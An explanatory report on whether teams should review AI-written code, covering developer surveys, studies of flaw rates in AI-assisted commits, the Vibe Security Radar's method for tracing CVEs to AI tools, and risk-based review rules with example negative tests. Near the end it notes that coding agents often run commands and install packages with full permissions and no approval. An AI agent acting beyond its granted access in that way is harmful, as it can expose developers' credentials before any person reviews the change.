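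In Sonar's survey, 48% of developers completely agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", 27% somewhat agreed and 14% disagreed. The 48% is Sonar's most quoted result, given as the share of developers who always check, but many of the other 52% probably check most of the time. However, "check" could mean anything from tracing every input to running the program once, and people tend to overstate their good habits.

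Only 4% of the same developers completely trusted AI-written code to work correctly, and 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Of these developers, 38% said reviewing AI-written code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's, and 27% said it took less. Those who skip checks may therefore do so more because they lack time than because they trust the code, but Sonar did not ask why. Sonar has an interest in the answers because it markets SonarQube as a way to verify AI-written code.

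Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety* that a third of security chiefs still rely on manual code review before launch. TechRadar tagged the article with the name of Salt Security, a vendor that probably supplied the survey. The figure is hard to interpret because relying on manual review leaves a serious gap if it is a company's only check, but follows the usual advice if the company also uses scanning and testing.

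### Whether people notice the flaws

The best-known experiment on this subject is from Stanford in 2023. *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. It attributes this to people examining fluent, tidy code less closely than their own rough drafts. The assistants of 2023 are long out of date, so the experiment is poor evidence of how many flaws developers would leave in today. The overconfidence could easily have persisted, because newer models write even tidier code.

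*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues, who describe this tendency as automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output too readily. They report that developers skip critical review and rate AI-written code as more secure than human-written code. This conflicts with the distrust reported in Sonar's survey, though a developer may distrust AI code in general and still accept a particular function without checking it.

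Both findings concern developers who check code they have just written with an assistant. A colleague who sees the change for the first time might do better. The studies of scanners offer indirect evidence of how well careful readers find flaws. People who inspected code from GitHub Copilot found far more flaws than CodeQL did. Firouzi and Ghafari's two reviewers knew which flaw to look for in each sample and agreed closely, but the two experts who labelled programs for Lunghi and colleagues often disagreed.

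The studies used different code, so the contrast between the two pairs of reviewers is only suggestive. But it would make sense for people to judge code more reliably when they have a specific question to answer. All of these reviewers also knew they were looking for security flaws, and none had a day's worth of other changes to approve, so reviewers in an ordinary team will probably find fewer flaws.

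### Comparing AI-written and human-written changes

Teams would need to review AI-written changes more closely if those changes contained more flaws than human ones. People often claim that they contain about 2.7 times as many. Trent (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*, traces this figure to "secondary analyses citing Veracode data". Veracode's benchmark can't have produced the ratio, because no human programmers attempted its tasks.

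IBM gives a more likely origin, a December 2025 study of open-source projects. The study found 2.74 times as many security issues in AI-assisted pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting approval, as in human-only ones, and 1.7 times as many issues of all kinds. The security issues are problems flagged in review, and attackers may not be able to exploit them. The issues are also counted per pull request, so the ratio would exceed 1 even for equally safe code if the AI-assisted requests were larger.

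IBM also cites a 2026 report by GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked passwords and access keys. Commits made with Anthropic's Claude Code exposed such secrets more than twice as often as human-only commits. This measure is closer to actual harm, since anyone who finds a working key can use it immediately.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* summarises a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. Python files had the highest flaw rate, with 12.1% containing at least one detectable flaw. This figure isn't comparable with Veracode's 44% failure rate, because many ordinary files contain no code where such a flaw could occur. It also doesn't show whether AI-written code is safer than human-written code, because there is no matching set of human-written files.

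A much larger comparison, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), suggests the opposite, at least for ordinary bugs. It estimated how often commits introduced bugs by finding the last commit to change a file before a bug fix. Commits by Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider came just before a fix 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as human commits in the same projects. The estimate is rough because 15% to 46% of later commits were missing from the data, so the commit that appeared to come just before a fix often wasn't the one that did. It also doesn't separate security flaws from other bugs.

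All these comparisons depend on knowing which code came from AI. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) identified AI-written commits in 6,699 projects, but only where one of 29 tools had left an explicit trace, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. According to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), these labels are self-declared, and a tool's name can also be a person's name. A programmer called Claude, for example, could be counted as an AI. The opposite error is probably more common, because developers can use an assistant without leaving a label. The "human" group then contains AI-written code, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

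### The Vibe Security Radar

Researchers at Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) count flaws that reached the public. Their tracker, the Vibe Security Radar, looks for published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. Most have a CVE number, which, unlike a CWE number, identifies one particular flaw in one product. The project's Vibe Security Radar methodology page describes the procedure:

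1. The system collects public security advisories and finds the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. It uses `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to trace the faulty lines to the commit that introduced them.
3. It searches that commit for signs of 40 AI tools, such as co-author lines and the email addresses of bots.
4. A language model examines the fix and the earlier commit, and judges whether the AI-written change really caused the flaw.

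The dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, including 43 of high or critical severity. The monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026). The total for the previous eight months was only about 20.

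The 78 flaws linked to AI were 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories, but this is not AI's share of new vulnerabilities. The system could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories, about 11,200, and the 78 were 0.7% of those. Many of the remaining flaws may also have come from AI tools that left no label. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026), Hanqing Zhao of SSLab said that the count was a lower bound and should not be read as a ratio.

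Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. Its developers appear to have written it largely with AI, but most of the traces are gone, so the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases. Those 20 made up more than a quarter of the 74 vulnerabilities on the Radar at the time. If AI had written all of OpenClaw's flawed code and left its labels in place, the total would have been about 350. How one project uses and labels AI code can therefore change the count more than a real change in the security of AI-written code would.

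Attribution also distorts comparisons between tools, because a tool that signs its commits will appear on the dashboard more often than an equally unsafe one that doesn't. Eight of the ten newest entries involve Claude Code, and two involve Devin, another coding agent.

The rise in early 2026 has several possible causes, including more AI-written code, more labelled commits and more people searching for flaws. Later counts will be even harder to interpret, because AI has become much better at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI (2026) reports that notable organisations published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A later rise in the Radar's count could therefore reflect better searching rather than more dangerous AI-written code.

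### Two flaws that a reviewer could catch

The Radar is more useful as a collection of cases. Every flaw on it got past whatever review the project had, though the advisories don't record whether anybody read the code. Two of the OpenClaw flaws concern allowlists, which are lists of the people who may send the assistant commands. This simplified Python version shows how such mistakes can look:

```python
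# Flaw 1: accepts a name that the sender can change
if sender.display_name in allowed or sender.id in allowed:
    run(command)

# Flaw 2: an empty list lets everyone in
if allowed and sender.id not in allowed:
    reject()
```

In the first case, an attacker who knows an approved user's ID can adopt it as a display name. In the second, the program rejects nobody if the team has not yet approved anyone, because Python treats an empty list as false and the condition fails. The team would expect it to reject everyone.

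An ordinary test with one approved sender and one stranger would pass in both cases. A scanner would also have trouble, because it can't determine that display names are changeable or what an empty list should mean. A reviewer could find both flaws by asking which of these values the sender controls and what happens when the list is empty.

### Whether review can keep pace

Trent argues that reviewing each AI-written pull request does not scale. Teams designed the process for the pace at which people write code. AI now produces more changes, often in larger batches, and its code looks plausible and passes the tests. Trent would rely mainly on automated checks, including approved package lists and a static analyser that blocks code with serious findings.

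Trent's own evidence makes a complete switch to automation difficult, however. Apiiro, a security company, reported that privilege-escalation paths, which are ways for users to gain powers they shouldn't have, rose by 322% with AI-assisted development, while design flaws rose by 153%. Trent does not say how much more code the companies were writing, so part of the increase may be due to volume. But scanners routinely miss these flaws, as Trent acknowledges, because finding them requires knowledge of the wider system, and line-by-line review misses them for the same reason. This supports fewer, better-informed reviews as much as it supports automation.

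Veracode's position is closer to Trent's than its support for code review might suggest. It tells business readers that flawed code is arriving "at a pace no security team can match", and in July it recommended mainly automated tools.

British officials have also put much of their emphasis on automation. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* covers a 24 March 2026 speech by Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Horne saw AI-written code as an opportunity to replace software that is "consistently vulnerable", provided that developers of AI tools design and train them not to introduce flaws.

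In a blog post the same day, the NCSC's Dave Chismon called the current risks of AI-written code intolerable for many organisations. Chismon's list of safeguards includes automated tests, threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system), and AI review of all code, whether a person or a model wrote it. It also includes fixed rules that limit what a program can do even after an attacker has taken control. These rules don't depend on anyone finding the flaw. If a shop's invoice service can read only invoices, an attacker who breaks into it can't reach the staff payroll.

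Neither Chismon's list nor the static analysis rule from Defra, the UK's environment department, requires a person to read every change. Under the Defra rule, AI-written code must pass SonarQube before a team can merge it. Defra's reason is that the tool catches problems that manual review might miss.

Reviewing a finished change may also come too late to prevent some harms. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* (2026) warns that many developers let coding agents act without asking for approval. These agents can run commands and install packages with the developer's full permissions. By the time a colleague reads the pull request, a malicious package may already have copied the developer's passwords, so limits on the agent's access have to apply while it is running.

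### Choosing which changes to read closely

A team can keep a person responsible for every change without reviewing them all equally closely. Suppose a team merges 200 changes a week and spends half an hour reviewing each, or 100 hours a week. If AI doubles the number of changes, the same process takes 200 hours. If 60 of the 400 changes affect something sensitive, the team could spend an hour on each of those, twice as long as before, and ten minutes on each of the rest, which comes to about 117 hours.

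SRLabs recommends extra requirements for AI-written changes that affect authorisation, identity, payments or policy. The team should write down what must always remain true, such as "customers can download only their own invoices". It should add at least one negative test, which checks that the program refuses something. And the reviewer must be able to explain the change without relying on a tool's output. For the invoice function, the negative test could be:

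```python
def test_other_customers_invoice():
    log_in_as("ann")
    response = get("/invoice?number=" + bens_invoice)
    assert response.status_code == 404
```

The original function fails this test because it sends Ann the invoice. The test will also catch a later change that removes the owner check, even if the reviewer is in a hurry.

Similar questions and tests suit other kinds of sensitive change:

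| The change affects | Questions for the reviewer | Negative test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logins | Can anyone reach this without logging in? | Send the request without a login |
| Permissions | Whose records can this user reach? What does an empty list allow? | Empty the allowlist and expect a refusal |
| Outside input | Which values can a stranger choose, and where do they end up? | Log a name that contains a line break and expect a single entry |
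| Payments | Can someone repeat or skip a step? | Submit the same refund twice |

These categories cover nine of the ten newest entries on the Radar, which involve logins, permissions or data from outside. The tenth is a flaw in a cryptographic library that an attacker can exploit only with physical access to the chip. In a web application, though, a large share of all changes may involve outside input, so the team may have to narrow that category, for example to new entry points and to code that passes outside data to a database, a web page or a log.

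Code-hosting services such as GitHub can require approval from particular people when a change affects listed files. This works well for a login module but would miss the invoice function if it was in an unlisted file. A second rule could require closer review whenever a change adds a web address, a database query or an outside package. The line `@app.get("/invoice")` would trigger it.

Both rules should apply whether or not a change is labelled as AI-written, because a missing owner check is just as dangerous when a person forgot it. An employer also may not know which changes involved AI, since Sonar found that 35% of developers used AI tools through personal accounts.

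Sorting changes this way will sometimes put a dangerous change in the ten-minute pile. A team can estimate how often this happens by choosing a few changes from that pile at random each week and giving them the full review. If reviewers keep finding serious flaws in them, the rules for what counts as sensitive are too narrow.
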